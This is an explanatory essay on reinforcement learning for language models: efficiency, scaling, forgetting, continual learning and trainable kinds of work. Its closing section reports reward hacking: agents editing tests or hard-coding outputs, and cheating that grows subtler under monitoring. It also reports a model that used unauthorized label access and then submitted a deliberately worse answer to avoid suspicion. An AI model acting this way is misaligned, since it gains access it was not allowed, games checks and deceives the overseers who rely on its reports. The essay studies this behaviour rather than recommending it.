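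Thinking Machines trained this model with RL on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each. Those 320,000 attempts provided at most 320,000 bits of information, and rank-1 LoRA did as well as training the whole network. Small LoRAs also matched full training for Qwen3-8B-Base on a larger and harder set of problems, but in SFT, low-rank LoRAs fell behind once the data exceeded what they could hold. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 5.3 million attempts, and Thinking Machines predicts that LoRA could reproduce its results too.

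Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method, TinyLoRA, fixes a few directions in which the network's weights can move and trains only how far they move along each. Every layer can share the same distances, so 13 trained numbers (26 bytes) change weights throughout the network.

Training only 13 parameters with reinforcement learning (RL) raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. Training 120 parameters raised it to 95%. Supervised fine-tuning with the same numbers of parameters reached only 83% and 84%, and it needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match RL.

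The 76% may understate the starting model's accuracy, because the same untrained model scored 88.2% on GSM8K in a second experiment in the paper. That experiment also covers harder problems, so it is better evidence. The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests, including GSM8K. The first and last rows come from an earlier study, so small differences between them and the other rows may not mean much.

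| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 13 | 50.1% | – |
| 196 | 53.2% | 43.7% |
| 392 | 54.4% | 52.8% |
| 100,352 | 54.6% | 55.0% |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2% | 59.5% |

Training just 13 parameters gave the Instruct model about two thirds of the improvement from full training, and training 196 gave it 87%. For the Math model, training 196 parameters gave only 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models for the same result. Larger models needed fewer than smaller ones.

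Since 26 bytes cannot hold much mathematics, the models must already have contained nearly all the mathematics they needed. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may mainly have taught the models to write longer answers, and that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. This fits the earlier finding that a trained model's choices at about 4% of the tokens recovered most of the gain from RL. But the experiments cover only mathematics, and they do not show that the changes from a much longer run, such as one that builds new procedures, could also fit into a few bytes.

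A small update can also take many attempts to find. The GSM8K run took 90,000 attempts to set the 13 numbers, making three passes through 7,500 problems with four attempts per problem in each pass.

### Returns on more computation

For pretraining, developers can forecast the loss of a large run from smaller ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar rule for RL. They found that the average success rate $R$ on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve as computation $C$ grows:

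$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the success rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling the run approaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount of compute at which the run has made half its possible gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is. With $B = 2$, about the value for the paper's best method, a run has made 20% of its possible gain at half of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 80% at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 94% at four times $C_{\text{mid}}$.

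The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for an hour) of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. The ceiling depended on the method as well as the model. In one comparison, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61, although the change made little difference in the final version of the method. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model passed the smaller one's final performance using a sixth as much RL computation.

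Toby Ord, of the University of Oxford, is more pessimistic. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he estimates from OpenAI's published charts that RL training needs 10,000 times as much computation to match the gain from using 100 times as much computation when the model answers. The web version, *How well does RL scale*, gives the figures behind this estimate. On the AIME competition, 100 times as much RL training raised o1's accuracy from about 33% to 66%, and 10,000 times as much, across o1 and o3, raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

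On Khatri and colleagues' curve with $B = 2$, a run needs only four times as much computation to go from 20% to 80% of its possible gain. Khatri and colleagues follow single runs on problems like those in training and exclude the slow start when fitting their curves, whereas Ord compares points on charts of a separate test, from runs whose details OpenAI has not published. Neither result shows how much ability improves with computation in general.

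*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a straight line in which every tenfold increase in computation brings the same gain. Both fitted the first 200 updates of two runs almost equally well. When the team extended the runs to nearly twice the computation, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the line, while the run on mathematics and code levelled off in line with the S-curve. Forecasts were good for mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. A developer near the middle of the curve therefore can't easily tell how close the ceiling is.

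### The cost of long attempts

In reinforcement learning, longer tasks give a model less information per token. Ord estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model late in pretraining gets about 3 bits from each token. A reasoning model that writes 10,000 tokens before it gets a grade receives at most 0.0001 bits per token, and an agent that writes a million tokens receives at most 0.000001.

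Ord acknowledges that these are only upper limits, that partial credit could add information, and that a bit about success may be more valuable than one about the wording of a hasty online comment. He suggests that RL's main drawback is its narrowness. Pretraining improves a model on thousands of subjects that nobody specifically targeted, whereas RL may improve it deeply but only on the tasks it practises. If so, good benchmark results are weaker evidence of a model's other abilities than they were when pretraining drove progress.

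The essay on information-theoretic inefficiency also describes RL as narrow. It argues that RL works on language models because pretraining has already brought them within a few bits of the desired behaviour, and that RL could never teach a language from scratch. An Atari agent starts with a random network and has to learn everything from the reward, which helps explain why it needs so much play.

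### Does SFT memorize and RL generalize?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu et al., 2025) seems to contradict the idea that RL is narrow. According to Cheng and colleagues' summary of the paper, models trained with RL on arithmetic and navigation tasks handled new rules and changes in the images better than models trained with SFT.

The title is too strong as a general statement. Yue and colleagues' distilled model learned by SFT, and it beat its base model at any number of attempts. What SFT teaches depends on the demonstrations. Suppose picture cards count as 10 in every training game, and the prompt states this rule each time. A model can then learn to use 10 without reading the rule, and it will fail when the rule changes. Demonstrations with several rules would remove this shortcut.

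RL on the same games doesn't reward reading the rule either. But if the model already reads it, RL on the model's own attempts is unlikely to change that habit, whereas training on demonstrations written by someone else may replace it. If this explanation is right, RL generalizes better partly because it changes less of the original model.

Cheng and colleagues' experiments show how much the match between the demonstrations and the model matters. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics, once with GRPO and once with SFT on 40,000 solutions by a larger Qwen model. After SFT, Gemma got worse on every kind of task outside mathematics. Qwen also got worse in many areas, but it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it scored higher than the models trained with RL. A Qwen model's solutions are presumably closer to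 what another Qwen model would write, so learning from them changes the model less.

RL made both Qwen and Gemma better at mathematics, but its effects on other tasks were mixed. On many of them, one model improved while the other got worse, even though both had trained on the same problems. The team also used a learning rate 50 times higher for SFT than for RL, and the larger updates could account for some of the extra damage from SFT.

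### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. It can happen even when the network has the capacity for both. For example, suppose a model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ has learned to output 1 when both inputs are 1, with weights of 0.5 and 0.5. If it is then trained only to output 0 when $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0$, the gradient changes only $w_1$, which falls to 0, and the output for the old example drops from 1 to 0.5. Weights of 0 and 1 would fit both examples, but training doesn't find them because the new loss doesn't include the old example.

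The usual way to reduce forgetting is to mix old examples into the new data, as InstructGPT's developers did with pretraining text. This requires having the old data and enough computation to keep training on it. Another way is to choose a training method that changes the model less.

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that forgetting tracks how far training moves a model from its starting behaviour, which KL divergence can measure. Suppose a base model solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and otherwise fails. The smallest change that makes it always succeed is to drop the failures and keep A and B in the same proportion, at 75% and 25%. The distance from the starting model $\pi_0$ is then

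$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = 0.75 \ln\frac{0.75}{0.30} + 0.25 \ln\frac{0.25}{0.10} = \ln 2.5 \approx 0.92$$

If SFT instead trains the model on demonstrations that all use B, the distance is $\ln 10$, or 2.3. If the demonstrations use a method that the model would choose once in a million attempts, the distance is 13.8. RL cannot easily reach such a method, because it reinforces only what the model already writes. In Cheng and colleagues' mathematical model, RL with a vanishingly weak KL penalty ends at exactly the 75 to 25 split. Without any penalty, it settles on A alone, at a distance of 1.2, which is still less than the 2.3 for SFT on B alone.

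On this account, the source of the data matters more than the reward. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Howard Chen and colleagues that also identifies on-policy data as a major reason why RL causes less forgetting. This account also explains why teaching Google's PaLM 2 facts it didn't know did so much more harm than training it on facts it already knew. The model would not have given the unfamiliar answers itself, so training had to change it a lot.

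A small distance doesn't guarantee that a model keeps its other abilities. Cheng and colleagues compared Qwen's solutions to 240 questions before and after RL and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies in 16 attempts, while the trained model used the same one every time. If RL makes the model more likely to use a strategy that suits mathematics, even on tasks that need a different one, the model can get worse at those tasks.

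### Learning after deployment

Developers normally stop changing a model's parameters when they release it, so whatever a user teaches it through in-context learning is gone in the next conversation. Some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations and add them to the prompt. These notes are useful but have the same limits as any other text in the context.

Storing experience this way takes a lot of memory. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, calculates that Llama 3 70B's working memory grows by 320 kilobytes for each token in its context, whereas its parameters hold only 0.075 bits for each of the 15 trillion tokens in its training data. A context of a million tokens would take 320 gigabytes, more than twice the size of the model. Newer designs compress this memory, and the figures measure storage, not how much the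 model has learned. But parameters clearly have to store training data far more selectively than working memory stores context.

One person's feedback is too little for ordinary RL to update the parameters instead. Suppose a user grades 20 tasks a day for 250 working days. That makes 5,000 attempts in a year, or at most 5,000 bits, and at this rate it would take more than 1,000 years to match R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts. The user also gives most tasks only once, so GRPO has no group of attempts to compare. (Tasks that a computer can repeat thousands of times are much easier to train on.)

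Companies can get around this by pooling data from users who all teach the model the same thing. Patel's example is Cursor, a code editor whose Tab feature learns from more than 400 million requests a day which suggested edits programmers accept. He knows of no released model that learns different things for different users in this way.

On-policy self-distillation is a possible way to learn more from a single session. The model acts as its own teacher:

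1. The model works with a user, and its context fills with instructions, corrections and results.
2. The same model, without that context, attempts a task.
3. The version with the context gives its probabilities for each token of the attempt.
4. Training moves the version without the context towards these probabilities.

One way to write the loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x, y_{<t})\big)\right]$$

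where $x$ is the task, $y$ is the attempt, $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$, and $c$ is the session that only the teacher can use. The student gets a signal on every token without any reward. It also doesn't have to memorize the transcript, as it would if SFT trained it to predict everything in the session. Because it learns from its own attempts, it should also forget less.

One weakness of the method is that once the student makes a mistake, the teacher has to comment on the rest of an attempt it would never have written. Patel mentions a fix in which the teacher rewrites the attempt from the mistake onwards. The student also learns any wrong conclusion the teacher drew from the session, which is harder to fix.

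By 2026, DeepSeek-V4's developers had successfully used on-policy distillation at a large scale for a different purpose, combining several specialist models into one. Each specialist had gone through its own SFT and RL, so this result does not show that a week with one user provides enough to learn from. Patel argues for self-distillation on the job and says it could arrive by the end of 2027, but reports no measurements of it.

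Patel also suggests a form of test-time training, in which a model uses extra computation to adapt its parameters to its current situation. The model would build a simulation of the user's work and practise there. EfficientZero did something similar for Atari games and needed only two hours of real play. An office is much harder to simulate than an Atari game, and Patel calls this idea far more speculative than self-distillation.

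### A basic gap or a matter of scale

Jerry Tworek, who worked on o1 and o3, recently left OpenAI to work on this problem. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he thinks models lack a good way to update what they know when they fail, and he would not call a system AGI (artificial general intelligence) unless it could work its way out of difficulties. GRPO is a clear example of his complaint, since it learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, even if a person could learn a lot from them.

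Patel argues that much of what makes an employee useful is particular to one organization, such as knowing who to ask and what usually goes wrong, and that no shared training run contains it. He thinks notes are a poor substitute for learning a skill, just as a student who has never played the saxophone will not play well by reading a previous beginner's notes.

Patel also sets out the opposing view, that models can do all this learning within a session. Training may be inefficient, but developers pay for it once and spread the cost over billions of uses. If new employees need six months to become useful, a long enough context could hold that much experience, and RL on a wide enough range of tasks would teach the model to use it well.

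Some evidence supports this. Models use information in a prompt more flexibly than information in their parameters, as the reversal curse showed, so moving a lesson into the parameters can make it less useful. Models have also become better at long tasks, but it is unclear whether practice on short tasks prepares them for months of work. Patel cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that performance may drop when a model handles longer contexts than it trained on. This is only weak evidence that short practice is not enough, since developers can also train on longer contexts.

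Lambert takes a position between the two in Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning*. He expects RL on current kinds of tasks to keep improving models, but thinks that learning continually from use would take a scientific breakthrough that nobody can schedule. He thinks RL mostly makes agents more reliable at the separate parts of a long job, and prompting joins the parts. He is also not sure that people should want a model that keeps training on them. Social media feeds already learn from each user's reactions, and a system that did the same in private conversations could have much more influence. He would rather have chatbots that remember past conversations, or models that learn on a user's own computer.

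## Which kinds of work can be trained, 2025 to 2026

Current models have uneven abilities. In 2026 they proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but they couldn't finish most of a set of office tasks that take a person an hour or two. Much of this unevenness arises because training by reward requires a result that can be checked and a task that the model can try many times.

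### Checking and repeating

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in *Verifiability* (2025), compares AI with the arrival of computers. In about 1980, the best way to predict whether a computer could take over a task was to ask whether a programmer could write down the rules for it, as with bookkeeping. For neural networks, he thinks the best predictor is whether the network can practise. As quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2025), he requires that a new attempt can start at any time, that many attempts are possible, and that an automatic process can reward each one. Abilities that cannot be practised this way have to come from imitation or from generalization, and he expects them to lag. (His examples of checkable goals include the time people spend watching videos, so a goal can be checkable without being good for anyone.)

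Patel puts more weight on whether a task can be repeated many times, which he calls "grindability" in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. A program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a web shop, yet agents have learned to use websites more slowly than to code. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a software project, but Amazon would soon block a thousand agents practising on its checkout page. Patel also mentions other causes of the slower progress, such as the shortage of good visual data in pretraining.

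Repetition helps separate good decisions from luck. Suppose one choice gives a project a 52% chance of success and another gives it 50%. With $n$ attempts at each, the measured difference has a standard error of about $0.71/\sqrt{n}$, so it takes about 5,000 attempts at each choice for the true difference to be twice the standard error. That many attempts are practical for a coding task that takes minutes, but the founder of a company makes each big decision only once.

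The two conditions give different predictions for different kinds of work:

| Work | Can a program check the result? | Can the model start again many times? | Expected progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | Yes | Yes | Fast |
| Software | Yes, as far as the tests go | Yes | Fast |
| Computer use | Usually | Only on copies of real websites | Slower, until developers build copies |
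| Experimental science | Some results, but theories can take decades | In simulators, rarely in laboratories | Mixed |
| Business decisions | Late, and with many possible causes | No | Slow |

### Mathematics

Mathematics has progressed as fast as the table predicts. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard problems whose answers a program can check. The best model scored about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 98%. The test's makers had corrected many problems by then, so the two scores are not exactly comparable, but the corrections can't explain much of the difference.

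Training on mathematics can go beyond problems with known answers, because a computer can check new proofs written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the example of DeepMind's AlphaProof, which started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs written by people and then generated a hundred million more by practising with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

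Open problems are a harder test, because no solution can be in the training data. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose the ones he found most difficult and interesting. Epoch published results for five models on 1 September 2026. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. Astra solved two problems, in 15 and 16 hours, and the other four models solved none.

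Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and larger budgets, and Astra solved three more problems at a total cost of over $220,000. It solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four attempts, while 172 attempts on most of the remaining problems solved none of them. Extra attempts therefore helped less than they would have if Astra had the same small chance of solving each problem.

By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. The count is a poor guide to the chance of success on any one problem, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many attempts failed. eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* makes the same criticism of ten results OpenAI announced in August. Epoch's own test, however, may understate what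 the models can do, because they must also write each proof in Lean. An OpenAI model's proof of another Erdős result took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly to derive a theorem that the Lean library lacked.

After a proof passes a Lean check, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found existing solutions in the literature.

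### Games without instructions

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 tests something closer to learning on the spot. The model plays simple turn-based games without instructions, and has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal. Members of the public could solve all of them. ARC Prize, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), gives two results for Astra on games that it keeps out of public view:

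| Harness | What the model keeps between turns | Best score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes it chooses to write | 62.7% | $26,000 |
| Provider Adapter | Its hidden reasoning, with long histories compressed | 99.9% | $19,000 |

Only the first score, 62.7%, can be compared fairly with the scores of most earlier models. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the standard harness. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still very large. The harness matters because a model that loses its reasoning after each turn has to reconstruct it from its notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) had already described what Sol gained from keeping its reasoning and compressing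 its history.

Astra worked out game rules it hadn't been given and wrote them down in its own compact notation. This is the best evidence in the 2026 results that training can produce a general skill at handling new situations. But these games have fixed rules and clear goals, so they meet both conditions for practice, and a developer could generate many similar ones. OpenAI credits Astra's abilities to its combined work on pretraining, RL and alignment. It has not published the training data, so outsiders can't tell how much similar practice Astra had or attribute its gains in games or mathematics to any one method.

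### Computer use

Computer use has improved more slowly. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) contains 108 tasks, such as filing an expense claim with evidence from emails, receipts and a bank account. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. The same model had scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, whose median task takes a person about two minutes.

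The models could mostly click the right buttons and write the necessary code. They failed because they forgot instructions, missed emails that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. These failures would be unsurprising if most of their practice tasks didn't change while the agent worked and had no user to ask, because an agent would then get no reward for checking its inbox again. The developers have not disclosed enough about their training to test this explanation.

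To make the tasks repeatable, the XLANG team built its own versions of 31 websites, including email, banking and team chat. Patel expects computer use to improve quickly once AI systems can build such copies cheaply. In November, Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard ranked Claude Opus 5 first, with 44.3% of tasks fully completed. It also listed the same model at the same effort setting with 31.4%, and did not explain the difference. Steel.dev, which tracks benchmark results, warns that an August release of the test changed both tasks and grading. It lists a 41.7% result for Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks that Anthropic had modified. Performance has probably improved since June, but it is uncertain by how much, and even in the best result the model left more than half of the tasks unfinished.

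### Software, research and business

Results are also uneven within software. On Snorkel's site, the best agents solve 65.8% of the tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.1, where they do software engineering by typing commands. The best score is 39.3% on Senior SWE-bench, which measures a "tasteful solve rate", and about 32% on SlopCode Bench, where the requirements keep changing. This is weak evidence because the tests differ in difficulty, but it fits the idea that training improves code most where a program can check for success.

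OpenAI's own research is a less artificial test. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success rate on tasks of several lengths from its researchers rose between January and July. On 6 September, the company said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI used its own metrics to judge this. An AI classifier judged success, and the figures leave out cases with uncertain outcomes.

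People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the text the agents wrote, though a plan is much shorter than the code that implements it. Both findings fit the two conditions. An agent can rerun a failed experiment, but the company finds out only once whether it chose the right research programme, perhaps years later.

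Science as a whole has the same problem. In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel argues that being able to test theories by experiment does not make science easy to train. In 1543, Copernicus's sun-centred model of the planets made less accurate predictions than Ptolemy's older Earth-centred one, so a reward for accuracy would have favoured Ptolemy. Astronomers did not make one decisive observation, the small yearly shift in the apparent positions of nearby stars, until 1838.

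The same reasoning can also be right in one case and wrong in another. Astronomers explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet, and found Neptune in 1846. They proposed another unseen planet to explain irregularities in Mercury's orbit, but it did not exist, and general relativity later explained the irregularities. No checker available at the time could have shown which proposal was right.

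This argument applies to choosing theories, but much other scientific work is easier to check. Astra has the highest score listed on Snorkel's site, 68.1%, for Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of tasks based on researchers' own work. A model can also practise designing materials in a simulator, if the simulator is accurate. Training should therefore help more with analysing data and searching among candidates than with deciding which ideas deserve decades of work.

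The best agents score 18.4% on Snorkel's test of managing sales processes, 25.1% on finance and 46.0% on legal work. Developers can train on tasks like these because the tests have automatic scores and can restart from the same point, so the low scores may only mean that few have done so yet. The scores don't show whether a model could learn to build a company or win an election, the cases Patel has in mind.

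### Rewards for partial success

Developers can make more work checkable by using a rubric, a list of requirements that a program or another model checks one at a time. If $c_i$ is 1 when an attempt meets requirement $i$ and 0 when it doesn't, and $w_i$ is the weight of that requirement, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

OSWorld 2.0 scores attempts this way, with about 27 checks per task, but for testing rather than training. In June, Claude Opus 4.8 earned an average of 54.8% of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6% of the tasks.

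Partial credit would help training on tasks where complete success is rare. Suppose four attempts at a task pass 9, 12, 15 and 24 of 27 equally weighted checks. If only full success is rewarded, all four attempts receive the same reward, so they give GRPO no training signal. If the reward is the fraction of checks passed, their advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and +1.60, and training makes the fourth attempt more likely.

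A rubric can also reward the wrong thing. In one example from the OSWorld team, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the checker looks only at the places along the way, so a driving route would also pass. Using a model as the judge also brings back over-optimization. The team limited model judgements to 11.5% of the total score, gave the judges yes-or-no questions, and tested them on wrong answers that looked right. A rubric for a business plan or a philosophical essay would have to rely much more on such judgements.

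### How far the training transfers

Developers can't build an environment for every task, so they rely heavily on models applying what they learn in training to new tasks. Patel says developers hope that training on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will teach models general skills, such as recovering from mistakes and making progress on a vague goal for weeks, and that models can pick up whatever else they need within a session.

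Controlled experiments, such as Cheng and colleagues' on mathematics-trained models and Abdulsalam and colleagues' on circuit shortcuts, have given mixed results. They used few kinds of task, so they can't rule out that training in thousands of environments would work better. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that it might.

Chetan Rane, who is in charge of RL environments at the data company Scale AI, takes a cautious view. In an interview with Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, he said that there was proof of some generalization but that there were "fundamental limitations". He also said that models from different companies were growing apart as each company chose which tasks to emphasize. If training on any varied set of tasks produced the same general skill, these choices would matter less. (Scale AI sells training data and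 environments, so it benefits if developers believe they need many of them.)

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that developers' spending is evidence against strong transfer. If models were about to learn new jobs as people do, nobody would need to pay for environments that teach them to use Excel. He describes a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that a network could easily be trained to do that. Patel argues that a person learns such a task without a special training run, and that jobs consist of hundreds of these tasks, which differ between laboratories and from day to day.

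But developers might reasonably pay for Excel environments even if their models could learn on the job, because teaching a common skill once is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it again. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but thinks it doesn't cover most of what particular jobs require.

Transfer from short tasks to long ones is especially important, because long tasks are slow to train on directly. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run had 10,400 updates. If each update has to wait for a new round of attempts to finish, the length of an attempt sets a minimum time for a run of that size, however many copies work in parallel:

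| Length of one attempt | Minimum time for 10,400 updates |
|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 72 days |
| 40 minutes | 289 days |
| 1 day | 28 years |
| 3 months | About 2,600 years |

Astra took roughly forty minutes for an OSWorld 2.0 task in OpenAI's test, according to Steel.dev. Developers can shorten training time by making fewer and larger updates, or by training on attempts from slightly older versions of the model. They can also reward intermediate steps. These methods don't come close to making three-month attempts practical, so a model that is good at projects of that length will probably have learned most of its skill on shorter ones.

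The evidence on long tasks is not encouraging so far. In the June OSWorld results, full completion rates fell almost to zero on the longest tasks, even though partial scores stayed high. But Astra's 16-hour proofs show that a model can work productively for that long when a checker provides feedback on whether each step is valid.

### Experience and world models

Silver and Sutton agree that training on human data has limits, but they expect agents to get past those limits by learning from their own experience. They argue that having people rate answers before anyone has tried them limits what a model can learn, because the model gets no credit for ideas that the raters underestimate. They think rewards should come from the consequences of trying an answer. For example, a person should judge a cake recipe by eating the cake and reporting how it tasted.

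Such an agent would learn continuously from one stream of experience lasting months or years. For example, a health assistant could combine a user's heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and adjust the combination when the user is dissatisfied. According to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026), Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, a company pursuing the idea.

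Silver and Sutton make a good case that the world has plenty of results to measure, but being able to check a result doesn't make the attempt repeatable. An assistant that gives advice about sleep can't replay the same morning with different advice, so it can't easily tell whether the advice or something else improved the user's sleep. They propose that agents learn a model of the world and plan with it, which would let the agents simulate repeated attempts. That worked for Atari and *Minecraft*, but a model of a person or an economy would have to be accurate in far more ways. Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that the RL systems that mastered simulated games never progressed to open-ended problems.

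Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the convolutional networks behind modern image recognition, rejects language models as a path to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data, and use that knowledge to predict the effects of their actions. The network that predicted planets' orbits without learning how gravity depends on distance is an example of the weakness he worries about. On ARC-AGI-3, the language model Astra built a working description of each game's rules and planned with it. This is evidence against a strong version of LeCun's view, though the games are far simpler than a kitchen or a street.

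### Predicted limits

AI systems have already passed several predicted limits. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Before ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people to learn a game, even when they eventually solved it. Models have also gone beyond reproducing known mathematics, which was another predicted limit. Quanta Magazine quotes Noga Alon of Princeton University, who has solved dozens of Erdős problems, as saying that AI is dramatically changing how mathematicians do research.

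Other predictions have overestimated what AI could do. Patel says that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all knowledge work. He concludes that these jobs require more than he had realized, and defends changing his definition of AGI for that reason. Critics can fairly reply that a definition that changes with every new model is hard to test.

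Silver and Sutton's claim that human data alone can't produce superhuman ability in many important fields still stands, mostly because nobody is testing it: leading developers now combine human data with RL. ARC Prize says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", since its games don't represent the complexity of the real world. Patel's doubts about business and scientific theory are also largely untested. FrontierMath, ARC-AGI-3, the Erdős problems and OSWorld 2.0 all consist of tasks a computer can restart and score. OpenAI's research tasks come closer to open-ended work, but people still choose the goals and often have to step in before an agent succeeds.

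## Models that work for the grade, 2025 to 2026

Reinforcement learning reinforces whatever behavior passes the check, and sometimes the easiest way to pass is to cheat. For instance, a coding agent can change a failing test or write a program that recognizes the test's inputs and prints the expected outputs. This is reward hacking, the language-model version of the specification gaming that kept the *CoastRunners* boat circling in its lagoon.

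Three claims need separate evidence, though discussions of the problem often combine them: that a model cheats on its training tasks, that it comes to choose its actions by what it believes the grader will reward (reward-seeking), and that bad behaviour spreads to situations unlike the training tasks. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* that a model may skip difficult tests out of habit, without reasoning about a grader. A reward-seeking model may behave well as long as it expects good behaviour to earn the reward.

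### Why cheating can pay

Some training tasks are broken. For example, a test may contradict the instructions, so no honest solution can pass. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a growing suspicion in 2026 that many RLVR tasks were malformed or impossible and mainly taught models to cheat.

On an impossible task, only cheating earns a reward. Suppose 15 of 16 attempts work honestly and fail, while one cheats and passes. GRPO gives rarer successes a larger advantage, so the cheating attempt gets +3.87, nearly four times what a correct attempt gets on a task the model solves half the time.

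A few broken tasks may do harm even if most tasks punish cheating. The table compares three ways of working on an invented training set by the share of attempts that pass.

| Kind of task | Share of training | Always honest | Always cheats | Cheats only where it will pass more often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 90% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Weak test | 8% | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| Impossible task | 2% | 0% | 80% | 80% |
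| Average | | 49% | 9% | 54% |

When nine tasks in ten are sound, a model that cheats on every task does very badly, but one that cheats selectively does better than an honest model. The sound tasks can't correct selective cheating, because the model works honestly on them. Cheating selectively requires predicting what the check will accept, so a mixture like this one also rewards learning about the grader.

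A check can be too weak even when the task is sound. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* studied problems that required a model to find a logical rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR stopped looking for rules and instead listed the right answer for each train. These lists passed because the checker only tested whether the output sorted the given trains correctly.

Penalizing detected cheating can favor subtle cheating over blatant cheating. If a monitor catches nine in ten blatant cheats but only one in ten subtle ones, a subtle cheat is rewarded nine times as often as a blatant one. Christiano (2026), one of the inventors of RLHF, warns in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* that models sometimes respond to penalties by cheating more cleverly. At least one model has hidden its success. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*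 (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos gained unauthorized access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

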